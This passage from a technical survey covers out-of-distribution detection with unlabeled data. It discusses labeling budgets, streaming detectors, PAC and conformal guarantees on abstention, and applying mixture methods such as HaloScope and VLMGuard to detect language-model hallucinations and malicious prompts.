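|---|---|---|
| 0 (SCONE) | 85.56% | 37.15% |
| 100 | 86.62% | 22.16% |
| 500 | 89.96% | 7.50% |
| 1,000 | 90.31% | 4.91% |
| 2,000 | 91.09% | 3.60% |

Labeling 1,000 images removes most of SCONE's detection errors and improves the classifier. With house numbers as the outliers, 1,000 labels gave an FPR95 of 0.12% and an accuracy of 88.26% on noisy images.

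Having labels matters more than choosing the images well. When Bai, Du and colleagues picked the 1,000 images at random, which would include about 100 outliers, FPR95 was 9.45%. That is about twice the error with τ but a quarter of SCONE's.

Choosing the wrong images can still waste a small labeling budget. Among the 100 images with the highest τ, 43 were OOD and 57 were noisy images of known classes. The 100 images closest to the threshold between ID and candidate outliers included only 6 OOD images, and training on this set gave an FPR95 of 41.72%, worse than SCONE with no labels. The detector needed many clear outliers here, whereas methods from active learning, the study of which examples to label, often select borderline cases.

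Without an annotator, SAL would treat all 100 top-scoring images as candidate outliers, but by the same count more than half of them show known classes. The filter does favor real outliers, since the wild data contained five times as many noisy images as outliers. But SAL would still train the detector to reject many images that the classifier should label.

Labels also helped with larger changes in style. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and the test is to classify images in a style that the labeled training set lacks. Average accuracy was 91.3% with human labels and 86.4% with SCONE, and most of the difference came from sketches. Most of the other methods compared were built to work without any images in the new style, so their lower scores are unsurprising.

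### Detectors that update on the stream

WOODS and SAL learn from a stored set of wild data. Other detectors update with every batch of inputs without changing the network. They store feature vectors from past inputs and score a new input by its similarity to them. Balachandran, an independent researcher, tested two such designs, modeled on the published detectors AdaODD and OODD. The AdaODD design adds the most familiar-looking inputs in each batch to a bank of ID examples. The OODD design adds the most unusual-looking ones to a dictionary of outliers, and later inputs that resemble those outliers get more OOD-like scores. Both designs treat the detector's own predictions as if they were true labels, which is known as pseudo-labeling.

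Wrong pseudo-labels can reinforce themselves. Suppose the detector adds a few odd photographs of ordinary scab to the dictionary. Similar photographs then score higher because they resemble the dictionary, so the detector adds them too. Balachandran writes ρ for the share of the dictionary that is really ID, and models the expected share of ID inputs among the next additions as a + bρ. If b is below 1, ρ settles at a/(1 − b) or 1, whichever is smaller. With a = 0.05, the dictionary ends up 10% ID when b = 0.5, but entirely ID when b = 0.95.

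In Balachandran's measurements, these detectors were close to the bad case. Across 96 combinations of network and data, covering images, text and documents, b was between 0.93 and 0.96, and a was about 0.05. When outliers arrived in bursts and π was at most 0.1, more than 90% of the dictionary was ID. AUROC fell by an average of 0.163 compared with the same detector without updates, and by 0.114 in a rerun with new random seeds. The ID bank lowered AUROC by only 0.026, presumably because the most familiar-looking inputs in a mostly ID stream really are ID.

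But reinforcement may not be the main reason for the collapse. Both designs have the quota problem again, because they add a fixed fraction of every batch to the dictionary. If outliers fill one batch in ten and the other nine contain none, nine tenths of the additions are ID no matter how good the scores are. Larger quotas also did more harm in Balachandran's tests, where the average loss of AUROC was 0.08 when the detector added 5% of each batch and 0.37 when it added half.

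Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, removes the quota and does not use the dictionary to select additions. It compares each input with a fixed reserve of ID examples and adds only inputs that look more unusual than about 99.4% of the reserve, so it usually adds little or nothing from a batch without outliers. In the main experiments, ID examples never made up more than 11.1% of the dictionary.

WARDEN prevents the harm but doesn't improve detection. It still ranks inputs by the original score, so its AUROC is the same as without updates. Even adding thousands of correctly identified ID examples to the ID bank changed AUROC by less than 0.005. These experiments used fixed features, so they don't rule out that updating the network could help.

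Leaving everything fixed also causes errors when the ID inputs drift. In the same experiments, a threshold set on training data to reject 10% of ID inputs rejected 19.4% of them at test time. WARDEN has a similar weakness because its guarantee requires its reserve to match the current ID inputs.

Results from neighboring fields are more favorable to updating. *MADCAT* (2025) adapts a malware detector to each month's new files, using an existing classifier's guesses to select equal numbers of harmless and malicious files. It beat the baseline and did only slightly worse than with true labels. *When Normality Shifts* (2026) detects anomalies in tabular data and assigns pseudo-labels only to high-confidence predictions. Wrong labels caused no lasting decline on the four datasets where the researchers tracked them. Filtering out suspect pseudo-labels improved average results over 15 datasets,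 though stricter filtering did not always help.

*Test-Time Curriculum for Open-Set AIGC Detection* (2026) describes a detector for AI-generated content that also adapts cautiously. It starts with a strict confidence threshold and takes in harder examples in later rounds, so that early mistakes are less likely to spread. Selecting by confidence may explain part of the difference from Balachandran's dictionaries, which had to add something from every batch.

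An operator can also adapt to changing data by retraining WOODS or SAL at intervals on recent wild data. If each run starts from the original classifier and labeled ID data, mistakes from one run don't carry over to the next. With the variant of SAL that adds low-scoring wild inputs to the ID training data, mistakes could carry over if the operator kept those additions between runs.

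## Choosing when to abstain, with a guarantee on the errors

To turn a detector's score into a decision, an operator must set a threshold, usually the one that rejects 5% of a sample of ID inputs held out from training. With 1,000 such inputs, the true rejection rate on ID inputs will be within about 1.4 percentage points of 5% in 19 cases out of 20. But the ID sample gives no information about how many OOD inputs the detector catches, which could be 95% or 10%.

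It also doesn't determine what fraction of abstentions are correct, which depends on π. If a detector rejects 5% of ID inputs and 90% of OOD inputs, 67% of its abstentions are correct at π = 0.1. At π = 0.01, only 15% are correct, because out of 10,000 inputs it rejects 90 OOD inputs and 495 ID inputs. For 90% of abstentions to be correct at π = 0.01, a detector that still catches 90% of OOD inputs could reject only about 10 of the 9,900 ID inputs, or 0.1%. FPR95 doesn't show whether a detector can do that.

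An operator may therefore want to limit the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts, or the share of abstentions that are mistakes. The first limit requires an upper bound on π, while the second doesn't require π.

### Limiting missed OOD inputs

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, estimate the OOD acceptance rate by rearranging the mixture formula:

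A_out = (A_wild − (1 − π)A_in) / π.

Zhang and colleagues used the same subtraction to train a classifier, but here the detector is already trained, and the subtraction only sets its threshold. The algorithm computes A_out at every threshold and picks the loosest one where the estimate is at most a target q.

The table gives made-up results for four thresholds when the true π is 0.1.

| ID accepted | Wild accepted | Estimated A_out, assuming π = 0.05 | Assuming π = 0.1 | Assuming π = 0.2 |
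|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87.5% | −55% | 20% | 57.5% |
| 90% | 82.0% | −70% | 10% | 50% |
| 80% | 72.4% | −72% | 4% | 42% |
| 60% | 54.1% | −58% | 1% | 30.5% |

Suppose the operator wants to miss at most 5% of OOD inputs. With the correct π, the algorithm picks the threshold in the third row. If the operator assumes π = 0.05, every estimate is negative and therefore below the target, so the algorithm picks the threshold in the first row or a looser one and misses at least 20% of OOD inputs. If the operator assumes π = 0.2, the estimates are too high and the algorithm picks a stricter threshold than any in the table. The stricter threshold still meets the 5% target, so an upper bound on π is enough for the guarantee.

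A loose upper bound is expensive, however. If the operator assumes a share π̂ above the true π, the formula gives

(π/π̂) · A_out + (1 − π/π̂) · A_in,

so accepted ID inputs look partly like missed outliers. With π̂ = 0.11 instead of 0.1, the weight on A_in is 0.09. To bring the estimate down to 5%, even a perfect detector has to reject at least 45% of ID inputs. With π̂ = 0.2, it has to reject at least 90%.

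Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues suggested basing the upper bound on domain knowledge, earlier data or inspection of some wild inputs. They also hoped for a way to estimate a tight upper bound from the data. Blanchard and colleagues had already proved that no useful bound of this kind is valid for all distributions, so such a method would need further assumptions. Inspection works, but it may make the formula unnecessary. If a grower checks 1,000 photographs and finds 100 of a new disease, the upper bound on π is about 0.12. With that bound, the detector would still have to reject most ordinary leaves. The grower could instead use those 100 photographs to set the threshold directly.

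### How much data the guarantee needs

The guarantee is of the type called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, meaning that it holds with high probability and up to a small error. Take n ID inputs and n wild inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold misses at most a share q + ε of OOD inputs, provided that

n > ½ · ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − π)/π)².

The last factor comes from the subtraction. A classical inequality limits the error in a measured acceptance rate at all thresholds at once. The formula multiplies the error in A_wild by 1/π and the error in A_in by (1 − π)/π, which add up to (2 − π)/π. An operator can use an upper bound on π in place of π in the formula, but the guarantee then also requires that the detector accept ID inputs at least as often as wild ones at every threshold.

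For δ = ε = 0.05, each sample needs about 7,900 inputs at π = 0.5, 315,000 at π = 0.1 and 35 million at π = 0.01. The CIFAR benchmark has 25,000 inputs per sample. At π = 0.1, this gives ε = 0.18, so the theorem can't guarantee a detection rate above 82%.

Unlike the bounds for WOODS, this bound has no term for the network's flexibility and applies to networks of any size, because the detector is fixed and only the threshold depends on the data. But a detector such as WOODS or SAL has already trained on its wild data and may have partly memorized them, so choosing its threshold this way would require fresh ID and wild samples. The guarantee also assumes the stationary setting, so the distribution of OOD inputs can't change after the operator sets the threshold, although their share can. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues say that the guarantee makes no sense against an adversary.

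They tested the algorithm on simulated data with nine features, in which outliers had unusual values for three or four of the features. The detector was an Isolation Forest, which scores an input by how quickly random splits of the data separate it from the rest. The table gives the average share of outliers detected when the target was 98%.

| π | 100 inputs per sample | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
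| 0.01 | 71.0% | 88.4% | 93.2% |
| 0.1 | 90.7% | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| 0.5 | 97.0% | 97.9% | 97.9% |

At π = 0.01, detection falls short even with 10,000 wild inputs, of which about 100 are outliers. Noise in the estimate also increases false rejections. With π = 0.1 and 10,000 inputs, the detector rejected 8.8% of ID inputs on average, compared with 3.7% at the ideal threshold.

The theorem is very conservative, though. At π = 0.1, 95 of 100 runs with 10,000 inputs reached a detection rate that the theorem guarantees only with about 860,000 inputs.

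On six standard tabular datasets with a 95% target, the false rejection rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues then tested values of π that were 0.2 to 1 percentage point too high. The detection rate rose by 1 to 5 points, but the false rejection rate rose by 1 to 33.6 points, which fits the calculation above.

*PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the work, covers how to divide a fixed amount of data between the two samples. When π is large, the wild sample should be the larger one. The paper also compares nine estimators of π for operators who don't know an upper bound on it, and reports that several give results usable in practice. The guarantee doesn't apply when π is estimated, because the estimate can fall below the true value.

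### Limiting mistaken abstentions

The false discovery rate is the expected share of mistakes among a detector's rejections. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, control it by comparing each new input with n held-out ID inputs. The conformal p-value of a new input is

p = (1 + number of held-out ID inputs that look at least as suspicious) / (n + 1).

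If the new input is ID, it is equally likely to take any rank among the held-out ones, so the chance that p is 0.05 or less is at most 5%. This is true for any score, even one that does not separate ID from OOD inputs.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method from 1995, sorts a batch of m p-values from smallest to largest. It then finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/m times the target rate, and rejects the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

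Suppose the orchard has 99 held-out leaf photographs and ten new photographs, and the grower accepts a false discovery rate of 20%. The most suspicious new photograph looks stranger than all 99, so its p-value is 1/100, or 0.01. The next three have p-values of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.15, and the other six are above 0.3. The limits for the first four are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, so the procedure rejects three photographs. If all ten photographs showed ordinary leaves, a cutoff of 0.05 would reject about 0.5 of them by chance, or 17% of the three rejections. Rejecting the fourth as well would require a cutoff of 0.15, which would reject about 1.5 by chance, or 38% of the four rejections.

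Bates and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate is at most 1 − π times the target. The procedure adapts to π without using it as an input, because a batch with few outliers has few small p-values and so gets a stricter cutoff. The guarantee doesn't limit missed outliers, so a detector that never rejects anything satisfies it.

The held-out sample also has to be large enough, because a p-value computed from n held-out inputs can't be below 1/(n + 1). With a 10% target and a batch of 1,000, rejecting a single outlier requires a p-value of at most 0.0001, which takes about 10,000 held-out inputs. Rejecting 100 outliers requires p-values of at most 0.01, which takes only about 100.

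The guarantee also holds only on average over the held-out samples an operator might have drawn, whereas each operator has just one. Bates and colleagues note that with 100 held-out inputs, a cutoff of 0.1 has a non-negligible chance of rejecting more than 15% of ID inputs. They offer larger p-values that are valid for a chosen share of held-out samples, such as 90%. With 1,000 held-out inputs, this raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the detector catches fewer outliers. The false discovery rate is also an average, taken over batches, and *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives bounds on the actual proportion of mistakes.

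### Learning the score from the inputs under test

Bates and colleagues train their score on ID data alone, so it can't learn what the outliers look like. Training a classifier to separate ID inputs from the new batch would fix that but spoil the p-values. The classifier would have learned to treat the batch's ordinary leaves as suspicious, while the held-out leaves would have had no such treatment. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*, solve this with a method called AdaDetect, which hides the held-out inputs in the batch:

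1. Split the ID sample into a training part and a held-out part.
2. Mix the held-out part with the new batch, without marking which is which.
3. Train a classifier to separate the training part from this mixture, and use its output as the score.
4. Compute each new input's p-value from the held-out scores and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

Training now treats a held-out leaf and an ordinary new leaf in the same way, so their scores remain comparable. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that swapping a held-out ID input with an ID input from the batch doesn't change the joint distribution of the data. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption. If a dirty camera blurs the new photographs, the assumption fails, and the procedure could reject blurred leaves far more often than the target allows.

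The third step is the ID-versus-wild reduction, but with a smaller share of OOD inputs in the mixture. For example, if a batch of 1,000 inputs contains 100 OOD inputs, adding 1,000 held-out inputs lowers the OOD share from 10% to 5%, which weakens the signal the classifier learns from.

Memorization is also less dangerous here. A network that memorized the whole mixture would give high scores to the held-out leaves as well as the new ones. The p-values would remain valid, but the procedure would find few outliers. AdaDetect therefore controls mistaken abstentions for any network.

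Marandon and colleagues tested the method with 5,000 ID inputs, batches of 1,000 at π = 0.1, and a target of 10%. The table gives the share of outliers found, averaged over 100 runs.

| Dataset | Isolation Forest, ID data only | AdaDetect, random forest | AdaDetect, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 45% | 99% | 76% |
| Credit card fraud | 39% | 85% | 80% |
| Network intrusions | 56% | 99% | 52% |
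| Mammography | 5% | 48% | 47% |
| Musk molecules | 0% | 4% | 11% |

The false discovery rate was at or below 10% in every case, but the share of outliers found varied widely. The choice of classifier mattered even more for images. With handwritten 4s as the ID data and 9s as the outliers, AdaDetect found 3% of the outliers with a random forest and 93% with a convolutional network. A convolutional network trained only on 4s found 3%, so the improvement required learning from the mixture, not just a network suited to images.

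AdaDetect must set aside part of the ID data, and its decisions can change with the random split. *Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2025) avoids the split by replacing p-values with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 for ID inputs, so the chance that an ID input gets 20 or more is at most 5%. The method uses all the ID data to train the score and to judge new inputs. Lee, Popov and Ren report that it finds more outliers than earlier methods, even when ID data are limited. They also extend it to ID inputs that have changed since training, but only if the operator knows how the distribution has shifted.

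*Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses inputs that are unusual only in the relationship between their variables, such as a photograph of blossom taken in autumn. Its p-values also use both held-out and new data.

Outliers in the held-out sample are usually less harmful than drift. They tend to have suspicious scores, so they raise the p-values of new inputs and make the detector abstain less often. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) confirms in experiments that contamination tends to reduce detection without increasing false rejections. Deleting every suspicious held-out input is risky because it would also remove unusual leaves that are not outliers, making similar new leaves look too strange. The paper proposes having people label a few of the suspicious inputs, such as 50, and removing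 only the confirmed outliers.

### Abstaining on likely errors as well

All these guarantees count any abstention on an ID input as a mistake. But if a leaf could equally well have scab or rust, a grower may prefer an abstention to a guess. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for abstaining on both likely errors and OOD inputs. Let c_in be the cost of rejecting an ID input and c_out the cost of accepting an OOD input, and let a wrong label on an accepted ID input cost 1 − c_in − c_out. The classifier should abstain on x when

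(1 − c_in − c_out) · (probability that the predicted label is wrong) + c_out · p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c_in.

The probability in the first term assumes that x is ID. With both c_in and c_out at 0.1, the rule gives these decisions for four invented photographs:

| Photograph | Probability of a wrong label | p_out/p_in | Left-hand side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scab | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.06 | Classify |
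| Scab or rust | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 | Abstain |
| Probably blossom | 0.02 | 2.0 | 0.216 | Abstain |
| Slightly odd leaf | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.114 | Abstain |

Each of the odd leaf's two problems is within the limit of 0.1 on its own, but together they exceed it, so the leaf does not pass. A threshold on softmax confidence alone would accept the probable blossom, because the classifier gives its label a probability close to 1.

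The method is called "plug-in" because it estimates the two unknown quantities and inserts them into the rule. The classifier's probabilities provide the first estimate. For the second, Narasimhan and colleagues train an extra output to separate ID inputs from wild ones, which gives an estimate of p_wild/p_in. They then subtract 1 − π and divide by π, following the mixture formula, to get p_out/p_in.

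WOODS can skip this conversion because it limits the share of *ID* inputs rejected. Narasimhan and colleagues let the operator limit the *total* share of abstentions, which is easier to plan for. But all detectors that abstain as often as this limit allows accept the same share of wild inputs, so minimizing wild acceptance doesn't separate good detectors from bad ones.

The conversion requires π. Narasimhan and colleagues estimate 1 − π by averaging p_wild/p_in over inputs that cannot be OOD, but in their experiments they used a random sample of ID inputs. Over all ID inputs, this average equals 1 − π only if no outliers fall where ID inputs occur. If π is 0.1 and half of the outliers fall there, the average is 0.95 and the estimate of π is 0.05. This error makes the density ratios wrong but doesn't change their ranking.

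They tested the rule on CIFAR-100 with wild data at π = 0.1 and the same kind of outliers at test time. The next table gives the average penalty for errors among accepted inputs over a range of abstention rates, with a missed OOD input penalized three times as much as a wrong label. Lower is better. The ID-only version replaces the density ratio with a score based on the size of the network's internal features.

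| Method | SVHN | Places365 | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.313 | 0.287 | 0.402 |
| Outlier exposure on wild data | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.264 |
| Plug-in rule, ID data only | 0.196 | 0.210 | 0.318 |
| Plug-in rule, wild data | 0.221 | 0.199 | 0.218 |

The wild-data version had the lowest cost on five of the seven outlier collections tested. When the wild outliers came from 300K Random Images instead, the ID-only version did better on four of five collections, even though 90% of that wild sample was OOD. The test sets were half OOD, which gives missed outliers much more weight than they would have in a deployment where π is 0.01.

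## Unlabeled language-model outputs as a mixture

The answers of a deployed large language model are also an unlabeled mixture. Some are true and others are hallucinations, meaning fluent statements that are false or unsupported. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) applies the mixture formula to these answers, with true answers in place of ID inputs and hallucinated ones in place of OOD inputs, so π is the share of hallucinated answers. Like SAL, HaloScope sorts the mixture by projecting it onto leading directions and then trains a classifier on the result, but it uses the language model's internal representations instead of gradients.

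### From embeddings to a classifier

At each layer, a language model represents each token (a word or part of one) as a list of several thousand numbers, called an embedding. HaloScope has six steps:

1. Run each question and its answer through the model, and take the last token's embedding at one chosen layer.
2. Subtract the average embedding of all the unlabeled pairs, which gives a centered embedding f_i for each pair i.
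3. Find the k directions v_1, …, v_k along which the centered embeddings vary most. These are the top singular vectors, and their singular values σ_1, …, σ_k measure how much the embeddings vary along each.
4. Give each pair the score ζ_i = (1/k) × [σ_1(f_i · v_1)² + … + σ_k(f_i · v_k)²].
5. Treat answers that score above a threshold T as candidate hallucinations and the rest as candidate truthful answers.
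6. Train a small network on the embeddings to separate the two groups, and use its output to judge new answers.

If most answers are true, the average embedding should lie close to those of the true answers, so hallucinated answers should lie farther from it and score higher.

Du, Xiao and Li tested this on four question-answering datasets. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and TriviaQA has 9,960 trivia questions. CoQA (7,983 questions) and TyDiQA-GP (3,696) pair each question with a passage that contains the answer. They reserved a quarter of each dataset for testing and 100 labeled questions for tuning. The model's answers to the remaining questions formed the unlabeled mixture. They counted an answer as truthful if its similarity to a reference answer, as measured by the learned metric BLEURT, was above 0.5.

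The table gives AUROC for Llama-2-7B-chat. Perplexity measures how improbable the model's answer is under the model's own probabilities. Semantic entropy compares ten sampled answers by meaning, and lexical similarity compares them by wording. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) trains a classifier to give a statement and its negation opposite truth values.

| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDiQA-GP |
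|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 56.8% | 72.1% | 69.5% | 78.5% |
| Semantic entropy | 62.2% | 73.2% | 63.2% | 73.9% |
| Lexical similarity | 55.7% | 76.0% | 74.7% | 44.4% |
| CCS, trained on the model's answers | 68.0% | 63.6% | 51.3% | 80.4% |
| HaloScope | 78.6% | 77.4% | 76.4% | 94.0% |

HaloScope's lead is large on TruthfulQA and TyDiQA-GP but under 2 points on the other two datasets. With OPT-6.7B, an older model, it also ranks first on all four, with AUROC between 72.4% and 81.0%.

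On TruthfulQA, a classifier trained on the same answers with true labels reached an AUROC of 81.0%, only 2.4 points more than HaloScope. But the test set has only about 200 questions, so an AUROC near 79% has a standard error of about 3 points. HaloScope's own score varied by about as much, from 75.5% with 500 unlabeled answers to 78.6% with 512.

### No clean sample

The image methods start with a large sample known to be ID, and HaloScope has no equivalent.

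| | SAL, images | HaloScope, text |
|---|---|---|
| Clean sample | 25,000 labeled ID images | None |
| Reference point | Average gradient of the ID images | Average embedding of the mixture |
| Threshold T | Set so that about 95% of ID images score below it | Chosen with 100 labeled answers |
| π in the main tests | 0.1, set by the experimenters | The share of questions the model gets wrong |

Without a clean sample, the ID-versus-wild reduction of Blanchard and colleagues can't be used. Swapping the two distributions and replacing π with 1 − π also gives the same P_wild, so unlabeled answers alone can't show which group is false. HaloScope has to assume that hallucinations are the answers far from the average, or learn from labels which group is false. An operator also needs some answers known to be true to set a threshold that accepts 95% of true answers.

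Human-written reference answers probably differ from the model's answers in style as well as truth, so they may be a poor substitute for them in training. In most of Du, Xiao and Li's tests, CCS did worse when trained on human-written answers than on the model's own (61.3% against 68.0% on TruthfulQA with Llama-2).

The method also relies on the 100 labeled answers more than the word "unlabeled" suggests. It uses them to choose the layer, k and T, and on TruthfulQA there is about one for every five unlabeled answers. The choice of layer matters a great deal. Middle layers work best, and summing the scores from all layers instead of choosing one lowered AUROC on TruthfulQA from 78.6% to 65.8%.

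### Are hallucinations rare, and does the leading direction find them?

Du, Xiao and Li expect π to be small or moderate in practice. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose true and hallucinated answers are equally spread out, and their average embeddings differ by a distance Δ along one direction. The overall average is then πΔ from the true group's average and (1 − π)Δ from the hallucinated group's. If v is that direction, hallucinated answers have a higher squared projection by, on average,

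(1 − π)²Δ² − π²Δ² = (1 − 2π)Δ².

But v will be that direction only if the embeddings vary most along it. The difference between the groups adds π(1 − π)Δ² to the variance along that direction. The table gives both quantities as multiples of Δ².

| π | Score advantage of hallucinations | Variance added by the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
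| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.40 | 0.21 |

When hallucinations are rare, the score would separate them well from true answers, but they have little influence on the leading direction. That direction is easiest to find when hallucinations make up half of the answers (π = 0.5), but the score then no longer separates the two groups, although hallucinations could still score higher if they were more widely scattered than true answers. Above half, the score ranks true answers as more suspicious, so labels would be needed to reverse it for a model that gets most questions wrong.

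The leading direction may well reflect topic rather than truth. Suppose the variance within each group is 1 along the truth direction, and the variance along a topic direction is 4. The truth direction has the larger total variance only if π(1 − π)Δ² is above 3, which requires Δ to be at least 5.8 at π = 0.1 and about 25 at π = 0.005. Using several directions makes it more likely that one of them tracks truth, but the others add noise to the score.

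Answer length is another competitor. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simple measures of answer length match or beat elaborate detectors such as semantic entropy on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It also reports that labels based on word overlap with a reference answer can inflate results. For Mistral on one dataset, the AUROC of EigenScore, which measures how widely the embeddings of repeated answers scatter, fell from 87.3% with overlap labels to 66.9% when another language model judged the answers. HaloScope was not in that comparison, but its BLEURT labels are also based on similarity to a reference.

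### Malicious prompts

*VLMGuard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies nearly the same procedure to user prompts for a model that reads both images and text. π is the share of malicious prompts, and the method again uses 100 labeled prompts to choose the layer, k and T. With π = 0.005, average AUROC over three test scenarios was 94.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 93.0% for LLaVA-1.6-7B. Asking GPT-5.4 to judge the prompts gave 89.4%.

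Their experiments confirm that the leading directions can reflect phrasing. Translating harmless prompts into another language and back raised their projection scores, which then overlapped more with those of malicious prompts. The trained classifier kept the two groups farther apart. Du, Xiao and Li likewise found that HaloScope's classifier beat the raw score on all four of their datasets.

VLMGuard still reached 88.2% in one scenario at π = 0.001, when the unlabeled set contained a single malicious prompt. One prompt is unlikely to determine the leading directions, so they probably came from variation among harmless prompts that also happens to distinguish malicious ones, in a layer chosen using labels.

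### HaloScope on newer models

*Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) reran HaloScope on newer models, where its lead over perplexity varied by model and dataset.

| Model | Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 71.4% | 76.3% | 52.6% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HaloScope | 70.6% | 76.2% | 76.1% | 62.7% |
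| Qwen-2.5-7B | Perplexity | 65.1% | 50.2% | 53.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | HaloScope | 81.3% | 73.4% | 76.6% | 65.7% |

HaloScope did no better on a larger Llama model. On Llama-3.1-70B, it scored 67.4% on TruthfulQA and 60.3% on SciQ, a set of science questions. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA fell to 63.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and 63.4% for Qwen-2.5-7B when GPT-4o, rather than BLEURT, labeled the answers.

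HaloScope did less well in a broader test. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with HaloScope, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets that include summarization, mathematics and code. For Qwen3-8B, HaloScope averaged 58.5%, compared with 64.8% for perplexity and 71.8% for asking the model whether its own answer was correct. SAPLMA, a classifier trained on embeddings with true labels, averaged 75.7%.

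Li and colleagues' version of HaloScope averaged the last layer's embeddings over the answer, whereas the original used the last token's embedding from a layer chosen by tuning. This difference may explain part of the drop. But they also chose the settings using labels from the whole training set, which should have helped their version. SAPLMA also used the last layer, so the layer contained information about truth that HaloScope failed to extract.

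Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, report an even clearer failure on Llama-3.3-70B. HaloScope scored between 48% and 51% on five datasets, which is no better than guessing, and 67% on a sixth, HaluBench. However, they describe HaloScope's score as reconstruction error, the part of an embedding that the leading directions leave out. This is nearly the opposite of ζ, so the failure may not carry over to the original method. Also, half the examples in four of the six datasets were hallucinations, and the simplified calculation gives the score no advantage at that proportion.

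Results under the name "HaloScope" can also come from a method trained with labels. *SpanUQ* (2026) lists an average AUROC of 82.0% for a version that compresses the embeddings and fits a logistic regression on about 17,000 training sequences, and it doesn't mention sorting an unlabeled mixture. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) combined singular vectors with a logistic regression trained on labels and reached between 91.7% and 94.4% on three datasets with Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using the best layer in each case. Labels can therefore make a difference between true and false answers easy to find even if it isn't the largest source of variation in the embeddings.

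### A few labels and a steering vector

Park and colleagues concluded that an ordinary model's embeddings don't separate true from false answers well enough, so they developed the Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV), a single list of numbers. They add it to the embeddings at one layer after the model has finished answering. This shifts the embeddings in all later layers without changing the model's weights.

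Training starts with 32 labeled answers for TruthfulQA, or 64 for the other datasets. It adjusts the vector so that the final embeddings of true answers gather around one center and those of hallucinated answers around another. The method then assigns the unlabeled answers to the two centers in the same proportions as the labeled answers, which serve as its estimate of π. It adds the 128 most confident assignments to the labeled set and trains again.

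The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 70.6% | 76.2% | 76.1% | 62.7% |
| TSV, labeled answers only | 80.9% | 80.8% | 82.0% | 71.2% |
| TSV, with unlabeled answers | 84.2% | 84.0% | 85.8% | 76.1% |
| TSV, all answers labeled | 85.5% | 87.2% | 88.6% | 78.0% |

TSV outperformed HaloScope with only its few labeled answers, and adding unlabeled answers improved its results by 3 to 5 points. Both methods also used 100 labeled questions for tuning, so on TruthfulQA TSV used 132 labels in total rather than just the 32 it was trained on.

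TSV is fairly robust to a wrong estimate of π. When Park and colleagues reversed the proportions of true and false answers in the labeled set, AUROC fell by 2.1 points on TruthfulQA and 3.1 on SciQ. Keeping only the most confident assignments probably limits the drop.

### Transfer between datasets

Du, Xiao and Li report that HaloScope transfers well. It scored 76.3% on TruthfulQA using directions found on TriviaQA, compared with 78.6% using directions found on TruthfulQA itself. However, the classifier was still trained on unlabeled TruthfulQA answers, so this test resembles retraining on recent wild data more than using an old detector on new questions. Du, Xiao and Li acknowledge that the method is less effective when the unlabeled and test data differ drastically. Du's doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), still lists training for such shifts as future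 work.

In a stricter test, Park and colleagues trained TSV on TruthfulQA and applied it unchanged to TriviaQA, where it scored 79.8%, compared with 84.0% when trained on TriviaQA. Both datasets consist of short factual questions without a supporting passage.

Transfer can fail badly between less similar tasks, even with labeled training data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained a classifier called DRIFT on how Llama-3.3-70B's embeddings change between layers. When trained on HaluBench, it scored 80.4% on held-out HaluBench answers but 52.2% on RAGTruth, where the model answers from retrieved documents. When trained on RAGTruth, it scored 43.7% on RAGTruth and 30.7% on HaluBench, so on both datasets it ranked most pairs of true and false answers in the wrong order.

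## How far the benchmark evidence reaches

The main results for WOODS, SAL and Medix are from the stationary setting, where the outliers in the wild data and the test set come from the same image collection.

Images from one collection often share a source, a typical framing and a resizing method as well as a subject. The errors TSL and STEP made on cropped and resized photographs showed how much a detector can rely on such traits. A detector that has only learned to recognize SVHN's image processing would do as well in this test as one that recognizes house numbers.

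Most of this shortcut disappears when the outliers come from a collection made in the same way as the ID data. Du and colleagues ran two such tests, the first with π = 0.1. The table gives FPR95, with the usual averages for comparison.

| ID data | Outliers, in the wild data and the test | WOODS | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|
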